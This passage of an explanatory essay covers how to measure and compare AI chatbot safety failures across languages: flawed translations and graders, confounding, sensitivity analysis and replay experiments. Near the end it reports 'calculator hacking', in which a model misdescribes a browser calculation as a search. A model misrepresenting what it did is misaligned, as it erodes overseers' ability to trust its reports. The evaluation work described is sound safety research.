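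Mathematics provides the clearest demonstration of a false gap between languages, since there is little dispute about which answers are right. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) re-examined MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. They tested 11 models on it with a standard scoring script. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points. It scored higher in Swahili (95.2%) and Telugu (92.4%) than in French, even though models learn from far more French text.

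Some of the translations had changed the problem. One German version asked how many girls were in the girl scouts, when the English asked how many were not. Another turned "5 less" into "5 times less". A model that solved the German problem correctly would get a different answer from the one in the answer key. (Some errors did no damage. Most models worked out that a stray "Thursday" should have been "Tuesday".)

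The scoring script also misread correct answers. It deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, which suits English. When a model answering in French wrote two thousand as "2.000", the script read it as 2. In Bengali, models often answered in Bengali numerals, while the answer key used Arabic ones. This was the main reason that Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, scored only 45.2% in Bengali. The script therefore had poor specificity in some languages, because it labelled right answers as failures.

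Peter and colleagues rewrote the script and corrected the problems, without changing the models. For GPT-5 in French, the new script read the numbers properly, which raised the score from 80.0% to 90.0%, and the corrected problems raised it to 98.4%. The English score rose to 99.6%, because they also reworded 22 faulty or ambiguous English problems. The remaining gap between the two languages was 1.2 points, or three problems out of 250.

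| Model and language | Gap to English before | Gap to English after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |

The smaller models kept much of their gap. GPT OSS 20B still solved only 81.2% of the problems in Swahili, compared with 99.6% in English. GPT-5 in French and GPT-5 Nano in Telugu both started with gaps of 17.6 points, and an analyst could not have known from the original scores that only one of them was almost entirely an artefact.

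The method probably exaggerates how far the gaps closed, because the team retranslated problems that most of the strong models had failed and kept revising them until models could solve them. This would also remove problems that were translated correctly but were harder in that language. This objection doesn't apply to the new script, which accounts for 10 of the 18.4 points that GPT-5 gained in French. The strongest models also now solve nearly every problem on this benchmark, so a harder benchmark might still reveal a gap, as Peter and colleagues acknowledge.

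Safety teams can make both kinds of mistake. A company that translates its Swahili conversations into English before grading them can drop a "not", as the German translators did.

### Graders of safety

Grading safety is harder than comparing numbers with a script, and safety graders' errors differ between languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents by a network of government AI institutes. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks included requests to commit fraud and situations in which the agents might leak private data. Human annotators and two grader models then marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. One grader model disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of attempts, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

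The graders were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both graders were stricter. Relying on the graders alone would therefore have made Mandarin look worse relative to most of the other languages than the human labels did.

The Japanese team's results show how this can reverse a ranking. In one set of tasks, the user's request was harmless but the agent could carry it out unsafely, for example by posting a password. The Japanese annotators, who labelled both languages, passed one agent on 28% of these tasks in English and 35% in Japanese. A grader model passed it on 72% in English and 48% in Japanese. The set contained a few dozen tasks at most, so the 7-point difference between languages in the annotators' labels could easily be chance. The 44-point difference between the annotators and the grader model on the English attempts is too large to attribute to chance.

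Comparisons between domains have the same weakness. When one of the graders disagreed with the Farsi annotators, it was mostly too lenient about fraud but more often too strict about leaks.

The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Each institute labelled its own languages, and Seah and colleagues note that annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful. Some of the variation between languages may therefore come from how strict the annotators were. Translation added further errors. If a name was translated in a task but not in the software tool the agent had to use, the tool could fail. If the agent then couldn't complete a harmless request, that was counted as a failure under the rules.

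A grader can also be worse in some languages for purely technical reasons. For *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a set of safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages, with English versions of each. To measure how often models refused the unsafe ones, they first used an existing detector, a small model that labels each reply as a refusal or not. It found few refusals in most of the African languages and more in English. From these results alone, an analyst would have concluded that models are much more likely to help with harmful requests in Yoruba, for example, than in English.

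But the detector had no specific training in African languages, and it processed only the first 512 tokens of a text. Tokenisers often split text in African languages into more tokens than English text, so a reply of the same length would reach that limit sooner. The team trained a new detector with a longer limit and better coverage of African languages, and this detector found more refusals in those languages.

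The two detectors clearly disagree, but it is less clear which one is closer to the truth. In the new detector's training data, every unsafe request came with a refusal and every safe request with a helpful answer. The detector received both the request and the reply, so it could have learned to recognise unsafe requests instead of refusals, and would then overcount refusals. Azime and colleagues also changed the input limit and the training at the same time. Running the new detector with its input cut at 512 tokens would show how much of the difference is due to the limit.

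They describe two further ways a grader can mislead. A model with weak Yoruba may produce a garbled reply, which a grader that checks only for harmful content will count as safe. Graders can also fail to return a verdict. Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no verdict for 5% of the unsafe requests in English and 36% of those in African languages, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost always returned one. If an analyst drops the cases without a verdict, the remaining ones are no longer comparable between languages.

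The choice of grader can affect safety ratings more than the language does. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models grade the same replies in English and five other languages. Some replies answered requests about violence and other overt harms, while the rest gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring. The graders largely agreed about the replies on overt harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the other replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, but the other graders mostly did not. A company using Haiku could therefore conclude that its chatbot is unsafe on finance, when a different grader would have labelled almost none of the same replies unsafe.

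### High agreement with human labels

Developers of safety tests often reply that they have checked their grader against people. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), for example, reports agreement above 92% on average across ten languages. An average of 92% is consistent with 93.3% agreement in nine languages and 80% in the tenth. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which covers an earlier exercise on chatbots by the same network of institutes, found disagreement above 5% in six of ten languages. Azime and colleagues summarise their check as agreement above 87%, but agreement was 87% to 90% for Yoruba and 92% to 96% for Amharic and Swahili.

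Two graders can likewise match overall but differ in one language. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the same 3,150 replies and describes them as highly consistent. They labelled 305 and 307 of about 315 English replies as safe, but 88 and 111 of the Swahili replies.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* does better than most by publishing agreement for each language. The 2026 benchmark reports 95.8% for English, 92.7% for Arabic and 91.4% for Finnish. But even when agreement is identical in two languages, their observed failure rates can differ though their true rates are the same. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% and agreement is 92% in both. If all the disagreements in one language are false alarms, its observed rate is 13%. If the disagreements in the other are half false alarms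 and half misses, its observed rate is 5%.

Agreement is also easy to achieve when almost every case has the same label. If 95% of replies are safe, a grader that labels everything safe agrees with people 95% of the time and catches no failures. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For replies about violence, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their graders agreed with each other about 90% of the time in every language, but alpha fell from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu. For advice, alpha was slightly below zero in all six languages, despite raw agreement of 74% to 79%. The study had no human labels, so these figures measure disagreement among graders rather than error, and alpha is unstable when one label dominates. Neither raw agreement nor alpha provides the sensitivity and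 specificity for each group, which a team needs to correct its failure rates.

Agreement rates for each language limit how much of a gap between languages can be due to grading. Each disagreement changes the count of failures by at most one, so the observed failure rate in a language can't differ from the rate based on human labels by more than the share of disagreements. With the figures for English and Arabic in *Lingua-SafetyBench*, grading errors could create a gap of at most 4.2 + 7.3 = 11.5 points, provided the checked sample resembles the full log. A gap of 30 points would need another cause. In the agentic exercise, the graders disagreed with people on at least 15% of attempts in every language, so the same calculation allows a false gap of 30 points or more. That is larger than the biggest difference between languages in the human labels, which was about 24 points.

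## Adjusting deployment logs for differences between groups

A company can find more failures in one group because that group uses its chatbot differently, even if the log is complete and the grader makes no mistakes. For example, a chatbot might fail in 1% of short sessions and 10% of long ones, in both English and Swahili, with short sessions making up 80% of its English sessions and 30% of its Swahili ones.

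| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Short sessions, of which 1% fail | 80% | 30% |
| Long sessions, of which 10% fail | 20% | 70% |
| Overall failure rate | 2.8% | 7.3% |

Swahili sessions fail 2.6 times as often as English ones, but sessions of the same length fail equally often in both languages.

### Standardisation

To standardise the rates, an analyst recomputes each group's failure rate as if both groups had the same mix of short and long sessions:

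standardised rate = (failure rate in short sessions × share of short sessions in the common mix) + (failure rate in long sessions × share of long sessions in the common mix)

With the English mix, the Swahili rate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, the same as the English rate. The rates would also be equal if both languages had any other mix in common. For example, if half the sessions in each language were short, both rates would be 5.5%.

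The choice of mix matters when the two languages have different failure rates at one session length but not at the other. Suppose long Swahili sessions fail 12% of the time instead of 10%. The gap is then 0.4 percentage points with the English mix but 1.4 points with the Swahili mix, which contains more long sessions. A company deciding whether to repair its Swahili service should use the Swahili mix, because it reflects the sessions its Swahili users have.

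### When the same adjustment hides a real effect

Suppose the two languages again have equal failure rates at each session length, but Swahili sessions run long because the model misunderstands Swahili. A user asks a simple question, gets an irrelevant answer and rephrases the question several times, until the conversation is long enough for the model to stop following its safety instructions. If the model understood Swahili as well as English, only 2.8% of Swahili sessions would fail, because 80% of them would be short. The language therefore adds 4.5 percentage points to the failure rate, entirely by making sessions longer.

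Length is now a mediator, so standardising by length removes the effect that language has through length. The adjusted gap of zero is a correct estimate of the direct effect. But a company that concluded from this that Swahili wasn't the problem would leave in place a fault that causes more than 60% of its Swahili failures.

As in the router example, the log would look the same if Swahili users brought longer tasks, so before drawing the causal graph, the analyst has to find out why sessions become long.

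Timing often helps with this. The model can influence the length of a session but not its opening message, so an analyst can sort sessions by the task the user arrived with. Suppose that 45% of Swahili users arrive with a long task and that misunderstandings make another 25% of Swahili sessions long, while English sessions are only as long as their tasks require. Without the misunderstandings, the Swahili failure rate would be 0.55 × 1% + 0.45 × 10% = 5.05%. Half of the 4.5-point gap then comes from the tasks and half from the model. Standardising by session length would still give a gap of zero.

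(Opening messages aren't entirely free of the model's influence. People who have learned over several months that a chatbot handles Swahili badly may stop bringing it difficult tasks.)

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out which causal graphs allow an adjustment to explain a gap in a model's performance between groups. They consider models that predict an outcome from a person's features without using the person's group. Controlling for the features explains the gap if the outcome depends on them in the same way in every group. If the groups differ only in how common the outcome is, the analyst has to control for the outcome instead. Neither adjustment is enough in the other graphs they study. They also compared racial and ethnic groups in American census data, where controlling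 for features explained more of the gaps in predicting whether someone earned over $50,000 than in predicting whether someone had public health insurance.

They also warn that an adjusted gap of zero doesn't distinguish a good model from a bad one. This applies to the session-length example even when length is a confounder. The chatbot may fail in long sessions only because its developer trained it on very few of them. Its Swahili users would then suffer most from a fault the developer could repair, and the adjusted comparison would show no gap.

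### Matching, weighting and regression

In matching, the analyst pairs each Swahili session with an English session of the same length and compares the outcomes. To match 1,000 Swahili sessions, 700 of them long, the analyst needs 700 long English sessions and 300 short ones. Only a fifth of English sessions are long, so the log must contain about 3,500 English sessions unless the analyst uses some of the long ones more than once.

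Weighting keeps all the English sessions but counts some more than others, so that their mix of short and long sessions matches the Swahili mix. Each short English session gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and each long one a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. Among 1,000 English sessions, the 8 failures in short sessions then count as 3 and the 20 failures in long sessions count as 70, which gives a failure rate of 7.3%, the same as the Swahili rate. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. Because the 200 long sessions carry 70% of the weight, the 1,000 sessions give only about as much precision as 390 equally weighted ones.

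Regression fits an equation to the log. In the example it would be

failure rate = 1% + (0 points if Swahili) + (9 points if long)

and the coefficient for Swahili is the adjusted gap. As a primer for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, explains, such an equation assumes that the trait has the same effect at every level of the confounder. If only long Swahili sessions were worse than English ones, the single coefficient would blend the two cases into a number that is true of neither. Adding a term for sessions that are both long and in Swahili solves this.

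Matching, weighting and regression can all reproduce the standardised result when there is one confounder with two levels. The methods differ when the analyst also adjusts for country, device, topic and model version. Exact matches then become scarce, weighting depends on a model of who writes in which language, and regression depends on a model of how failures arise.

These adjustment methods all need overlap, which means that every kind of session in the comparison must occur in both groups. Suppose the company offers its chatbot by text message in Swahili but not in English, so there are no data on how text-message users would have fared in English. Matching drops these Swahili sessions, so its estimate covers only the remaining users. Regression extrapolates from other sessions instead. This is worse, because it produces a coefficient without alerting anyone to the missing data.

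Weighted estimates also become imprecise when the groups overlap little. If only 2% of English sessions were long, each long session would need a weight of 35 to match the Swahili mix, and 1,000 weighted English sessions would give about as much precision as 41 unweighted ones. One more failure in a long session would raise the weighted English failure rate by 3.5 percentage points.

### The other coefficients in a regression

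A regression produces a coefficient for every variable in it, and readers tend to interpret them all the same way. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named this mistake after the table in which medical papers usually list the coefficients. In their example, a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke adjusts for smoking and age, because each could influence both infection and stroke. The coefficient for HIV then estimates its total effect, but the coefficient for smoking estimates only a direct effect, because the regression holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely.

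The same thing can happen with the chatbot. Suppose a second team wants to know whether long sessions cause failures. It rightly includes language in its regression, because language affects session length and might also affect failures in other ways. The coefficient is 9 points for length and zero for language. If the model's misunderstandings make Swahili sessions long, a reader who concludes from the zero that language has no effect has mistaken the direct effect for the total effect, which is 4.5 points.

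Westreich and Greenland then add a hidden variable that influences both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient remains valid, but the smoking coefficient is now confounded. The age coefficient is also biased, because smoking is a collider between age and the hidden variable.

In the chatbot's log, task difficulty could be such a hidden variable, since hard tasks take longer and fail more. Long English sessions are then mostly hard tasks, whereas many long Swahili sessions are easy tasks that the model misunderstood. A regression that compares sessions of similar length would therefore compare easy Swahili tasks with hard English ones, and could make Swahili look safer than English. Adjusting for a mediator can thus reverse the sign of an effect as well as hide it.

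An analyst can't solve this by choosing the right rows of the table, because a single model applies the same adjustments to every variable in it, as *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out. Westreich and Greenland recommend a separate model for each total effect. To estimate the total effect of Swahili on failures, the company would leave out session length and adjust only for things that could influence both the language and the failures, such as the user's country.

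### Adjusting for what people ask

The most important difference between groups is often what they ask for, which logs record only as text. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context contain enough information to remove confounding when a router chooses the model. The same question applies to comparisons between languages.

Analysts adjust for text in two main ways. They have a language model assign each opening message to a topic, or they convert the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. They should leave out the rest of the conversation, because the deployed model's replies influence it.

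Either way, some information is lost. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish facts that were never in the text, such as who wrote it, from facts that a human reader would see but the numerical representation leaves out. They study how to predict a model's performance on a new body of text from its performance on an old one, the same calculation as predicting how English sessions would go with the Swahili mix. Their "doubly robust" estimator combines weighting with a model of the outcome. It gives the right answer if either one is correct, but neither can be correct if the representation omits something important.

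They derive a limit on the resulting error:

error ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The analyst can estimate two of these quantities from the log. σ measures how badly the representation predicts the outcome, and ν measures how much the two groups differ in it. The other three concern the omitted information. C_Y increases with how much that information would improve predictions of the outcome, C_D increases with how far apart it would put the groups, and ρ measures how strongly these two contributions are correlated. The analyst has to assume values for these three quantities, using variables in the log as a guide.

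The session-length example provides a check. For an analyst who predicts the Swahili rate from English sessions and ignores length, σ = 0.165, ν = 1, C_Y = 0.218, C_D = 1.25 and ρ = 1. The product is 0.045, or 4.5 points, which is the entire gap.

Topic labels create a further problem if they are less accurate in one language. Suppose that Swahili users really do bring longer tasks and that the model treats both languages alike. A classifier reads each opening message and labels the task as short or long. It is always right in English but mislabels 20% of the Swahili messages. More than a third of the Swahili tasks labelled short are then actually long, so the failure rate for tasks with that label is 4.3% instead of 1%. Standardising by these labels with the English mix gives a failure rate of 5.3% for Swahili and 2.8% for English. Accurate labels would have removed the gap between the languages,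 but with these labels more than half of it remains.

Making the classifier as inaccurate in English as in Swahili wouldn't help, since the remaining gap would then be 3.1 points. But unequal errors can also create a gap where none exists. If both groups had the English mix of tasks, their raw failure rates would both be 2.8%, yet after adjustment with the same faulty labels, the Swahili rate would appear to be only 2.3%.

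Analysts can test a classifier by giving it the same requests in both languages, in careful translations, and counting how often the label changes.

Embeddings avoid crude categories but can fail in a way that is harder to notice. If an embedding encodes a message's language, the English and Swahili messages hardly overlap. Pfohl and colleagues show that controlling for features then appears to explain any performance gap, whatever its cause. Their method compares a group with a weighted average of the whole population, giving the most weight to cases that resemble the group. If only Swahili messages resemble Swahili messages, the analyst compares the Swahili group with itself and finds no difference.

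### Comparisons that cancel hidden differences

Some comparisons remove differences between users that the log doesn't record. If a chatbot has bilingual users, an analyst can compare each person's Swahili sessions with the same person's English ones. This controls for age, education, income and anything else that stays the same for that person. Suppose 1,000 people have one session in each language, and 50 have a failure only in Swahili while 20 have one only in English. People whose two sessions ended the same way don't affect this comparison, so the odds of failure are 50 / 20 = 2.5 times as high in Swahili.

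Comparing the same person's conversations in two languages doesn't adjust for things that change when the person switches language. For example, someone might write to the chatbot about work in English and about family illness in Swahili, and those topics carry different risks. Bilingual people may also write Swahili differently from people who speak only Swahili, so the result may not apply to the users who depend most on the Swahili service.

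The reason users switch languages can also bias the comparison. Suppose every attempt has a 10% chance of failing in either language, and users try again in English only when a Swahili attempt has failed. An analyst comparing these pairs would find a failure rate of 100% in Swahili and 10% in English, even though the two languages are equally safe. Excluding the English retries would not fully fix this, because the analyst would also have to exclude the Swahili failures that prompted them.

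A staggered rollout, in which a company changes its system in some places before others, allows another comparison. Suppose a company gives its model additional safety training in Swahili and releases it in Kenya in March and in Tanzania in June. Between February and April, the failure rate for Swahili messages falls from 7.3% to 5.0% in Kenya and from 7.0% to 6.4% in Tanzania. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in Tanzania from the change in Kenya:

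(5.0 − 7.3) − (6.4 − 7.0) = −1.7 points

Subtracting Tanzania's change from Kenya's removes the constant differences between the countries and any change that affected them equally, such as a new grader. This assumes that without the new model, Kenya's rate would have fallen by 0.6 points, as Tanzania's did. The analyst can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months, and whether Tanzania's rate drops when the model arrives there in June. The estimate is more useful for a repair because it directly tests a mechanism, the additional training, rather than the effect of Swahili.

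*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests two ways to use incident data to test whether failures are more likely to cause harm when AI systems act with less human oversight. The first uses the fact that some jurisdictions require human control earlier than others. The second uses rules that require human review above a certain risk score. Cases just above the cut-off should closely resemble cases just below it, except that a person checked the ones above. The paper leaves both studies to future work. A company could make the same comparison around the cut-off of a router that sends messages above a certain difficulty score to a larger model.

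Rollout comparisons also assume that what happens in one place doesn't affect the other. This fails if Kenyan users find a way around the new model's safeguards and share it with Tanzanians. *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding* (Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah, 2026) develops a method for such cases and applies it to vaccination and COVID-19 deaths in American counties. The method also allows places to respond differently to the same hidden shock, whereas difference-in-differences assumes they all respond equally. But the analyst has to know in advance which places influence which, and a chatbot company may not know how its users share prompts.

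A negative control tests for hidden differences by using an outcome that the suspected cause can't affect. Time-outs are a candidate, since the quality of a model's Swahili shouldn't determine whether a server responds in time. If Swahili sessions time out more often even after adjustment, the groups must still differ in some other way, perhaps in their internet connections or servers.

The control should be an outcome that language doesn't affect. Time-outs may not qualify, because Swahili text may take more tokens than English text with the same meaning, so the model may need longer to write a reply. Connections that fail before the message reaches the model are a safer choice. Equal failure rates are only modest reassurance. They are evidence against hidden differences that would affect connections, but they can't show whether one group asks more dangerous questions, since that doesn't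 affect how often connections fail.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst who can't rule out hidden confounders can still calculate how strong they would have to be. Cornfield and colleagues did this in the 1950s for smoking and lung cancer, and Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, extended the calculation to confounders of any kind or number. It uses two ratios. Let g be how many times more common some level of the confounder is in one group than in the other, and let f be how many times more likely a failure is at the confounder's most dangerous level than at its safest. The most by which the confounder can inflate the ratio of the two groups' failure rates is the bias factor

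B = (g × f) / (g + f − 1)

Suppose the company never recorded session length. Long sessions are 70 / 20 = 3.5 times as common in Swahili as in English, and they fail 10 times as often as short ones, so the bias factor B is 35 / 12.5 = 2.8. The observed ratio is 2.6, so session length could explain the whole difference. B is higher than the observed ratio because it describes the worst case, in which all Swahili sessions and 29% of English ones would be long.

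In practice nobody knows g and f for a confounder that nobody measured. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, therefore introduced the E-value, the smallest value that is enough to explain the observed ratio RR when g and f are equal:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The chatbot's E-value is 2.61 + √(2.61 × 1.61), or about 4.65. For odds ratios from a logistic regression, *Confounder Selection and Sensitivity Analyses to Unmeasured Confounding* advises using the odds ratio in this formula if failures are rare (below 15%) and its square root if they aren't.

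One of the two ratios can be below the E-value of 4.65 if the other is far enough above it. With g at 3.5, for instance, f has to be at least 7.3. Srivastava and Sah describe the E-value as a minimum for both ratios, but session length is a counterexample, since its ratios are 3.5 and 10. Each ratio does have to be at least as large as the observed ratio, a limit that goes back to Cornfield. Something only twice as common in Swahili sessions can't explain a ratio of 2.6 on its own, however dangerous it is.

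VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. If the example's rates came from 2,000 sessions in each language, the interval for the ratio would start at about 1.9, which has an E-value of 3.3. Researchers often omit this second E-value. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, cite a review in which 33 of 87 articles gave an E-value only for the main estimate.

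The E-value is particularly useful for large logs, in which almost any difference is statistically significant. With enough sessions, a company can be certain that one group's failure rate is 1.1 times another's, but the E-value is only 1.4, so a fairly weak confounder could account for the difference. Similarly, in one of VanderWeele and Ding's medical examples, breastfed children had 0.80 times the risk of leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001, but the E-value was just 1.8.

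VanderWeele and Mathur advise judging whether an E-value is large by comparing it with the strength of the confounders that the analyst did measure. They warn that even a large one is weak evidence if several important confounders are missing. Most deployment logs have this problem, since they may lack the user's age, expertise and reason for asking. The E-value also doesn't account for grading errors, selective reporting or an analyst mistaking a mediator for a confounder.

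### Bounds for missing reports

The economist Charles Manski proposed handling missing outcomes by assuming the best case and then the worst. Suppose the chatbot asks users at the end of each session whether something went wrong. Users answer after 90% of English sessions and 60% of Swahili ones, and the failure rates among these sessions are 2.8% and 7.3%. If none of the other sessions failed, the true English rate is 0.9 × 2.8% = 2.5%. If all of them failed, it is 12.5%. For Swahili, the bounds are 4.4% and 44.4%. Since the two ranges overlap, we can't tell from the answers alone which language has the higher failure rate.

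The bounds are wide because they don't rely on any assumption about the people who didn't answer. If we assume that sessions without an answer failed between half and twice as often as those with one, the ranges shrink to 2.7–3.1% for English and 5.8–10.2% for Swahili, so the failure rate is clearly higher for Swahili. Readers who reject this assumption can substitute their own and see whether the conclusion changes.

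Srivastava and Sah suggest using Manski's bounds for public incident databases, where they are much less informative. In the earlier chatbot example, users reported 20 failures per million English sessions and 6 per million in another language. Almost every session lacks a report, so without further assumptions the failure rate could be anything up to 100%. If the analyst assumes that users report between 2% and 20% of failures in each language, the range is 100 to 1,000 failures per million sessions for English and 30 to 300 for the other language. The true rates in that example were 100 for English, the bottom of its range, and 300 for the other language, the top of its range, but an analyst couldn't tell this from the reports alone.

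### Groups found by software

An analyst usually starts with a trait that somebody already suspects matters, such as language. Slice discovery tools instead search for groups by clustering similar cases that the model got wrong. A person then has to work out what the cases in each cluster have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. The experiment comes from an earlier period of AI and used photographs rather than conversations. The researchers trained a small model to detect objects such as trains and broccoli, then ran two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 photographs and described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. Some sets came from the tools, and others were chosen at random from the model's errors.

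The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description and found enough for 136 of the 180. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on pictures of the same object in general. By this standard, 51% of the descriptions were correct: 73% with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

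Descriptions that fitted the set well were no more likely to be correct. Of all the descriptions from the two tools, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs. Three students saw each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets.

Johnson and colleagues think the tools mislead people because the tools look for errors. A tool may show 20 pictures of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many that it got right. Somebody who reads 20 failed conversations and notices that most are about medicine can likewise be misled into thinking that the model fails more often on medicine. As with the pictures, the remedy is to draw a new sample, in this case of medical conversations including the successful ones, and measure the share that failed.

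Even a correct description only predicts where failures occur and doesn't explain them. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) examines causation for a related kind of tool, which searches for subgroups in which two populations have different outcomes. It shows that such a difference is causal if the features are enough to remove all confounding between population and outcome, and if, within the subgroup, they no longer depend on which population a case comes from. Software can check the second condition but not the first. Given the chatbot's log, such a tool would find no difference between English and Swahili in either short or long sessions, even if the model misunderstood every Swahili speaker who ended up in a long session.

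## Replays and experiments that change one thing at a time

Even after an analyst adjusts for the recorded differences between groups in a log, the groups may still differ in ways nobody recorded. A replay avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same message. The analyst takes a Swahili message from the log and runs it through the model again, along with an English translation. Both versions make the same user's request for the same reason, so differences between users can't explain why the model fails more often on one of them.

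A language model with fixed weights and no stored memory of the user begins every run in the same state, so investigators can replay a case and change one thing. Doctors can't do this with patients. Even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn, the illness may have changed by the time the second treatment starts, or the first may still be having an effect.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe reply on one run and an unsafe one on the next. A replay therefore estimates a difference between two probabilities:

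effect for one message = P(failure | Swahili version) − P(failure | English version)

The average over many messages is the average effect of the language.

### The steps of a replay

The analyst first draws a random sample of logged messages, including those that nobody flagged. If the question is about Swahili users, the sample should come from the Swahili log, because the effect may be different for the messages English users send.

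Next, the analyst should edit only the trait. The analyst should also generate a new reply to the unedited message instead of reusing the logged one, because the company may have updated the model since then. A third version, paraphrased in Swahili, is a useful control. If the paraphrase changes the failure rate as much as the translation does, the language is probably not responsible.

The model then answers each version, a grader labels the replies without knowing which version they belong to, and the analyst compares the results within each pair. Suppose 10% of messages are risky and get an unsafe reply 50% of the time in Swahili and 20% of the time in English, while all other messages get safe replies. The true effect of using Swahili is 5% − 2% = 3 percentage points. If the model answers each version of 1,000 messages once, about 40 messages will fail only in Swahili and about 10 only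 in English. The difference, 30 in 1,000, matches the true effect. Counting only the 40 would exaggerate it, because some of those failures happened by chance and could equally have happened in English.

The precision depends on the number of messages, n, and the number of replies to each version, k:

variance of the estimate = (V + W / k) / n

V measures how much the true effect varies between messages, and W measures the randomness of the replies to a given message. In the example, V is 0.0081 and W is 0.041, so one reply to each version of 1,000 messages gives a 95% margin of error of 1.4 points. Ten replies to each version reduce it to 0.7 points, but using the same amount of computing for one reply to each version of 10,000 messages reduces it to 0.4 points. Repeated replies are mainly useful for finding out which messages are risky.

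### Swapping names in ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large replay that changed only the user's name. It tested six OpenAI models, all since superseded. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, for example from its memory feature. The researchers took 1.1 million opening messages from paying users, attached names typical of women or men and of four racial or ethnic groups, and generated replies. They used only opening messages because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

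GPT-4o graded the replies in pairs. For gender, it had to choose which would be a harmful stereotype: giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man, the reverse, or neither. The researchers hid which reply belonged to which name. In an earlier version that showed this, GPT-4o rated nearly every difference as harmful, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the labels.

They also subtracted the stereotypes that arise by chance. Suppose a request for project ideas gets an education project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype. The reverse happens in another quarter, so the net rate is zero.

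On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when it was asked to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no significant difference in the quality of replies. The gender results are the most reliable, because the correlation between the grader's ratings and people's ratings was 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names.

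GPT-4o mini's rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. A replay therefore has to present the trait to the model the same way the product does.

The study measures the effect of a signal, the name, which is similar to how Greiner and Rubin define a perceived trait. Women and men may also write differently or ask about different things, and Eloundou and colleagues note that swapping names can't detect biases that arise from these differences. A log could therefore show a large gap between women and men even if names had no effect. The study used only English messages.

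### Replaying real traffic with a new model

OpenAI has since used replays to compare models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. A grader checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers compared how often these occurred in the replays and in real traffic after the newer model's release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

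OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the rates predicted by the replays had a median error of a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. One predicted rate was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search.

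To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The model and messages were the same as in the real product, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay's technical set-up. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.
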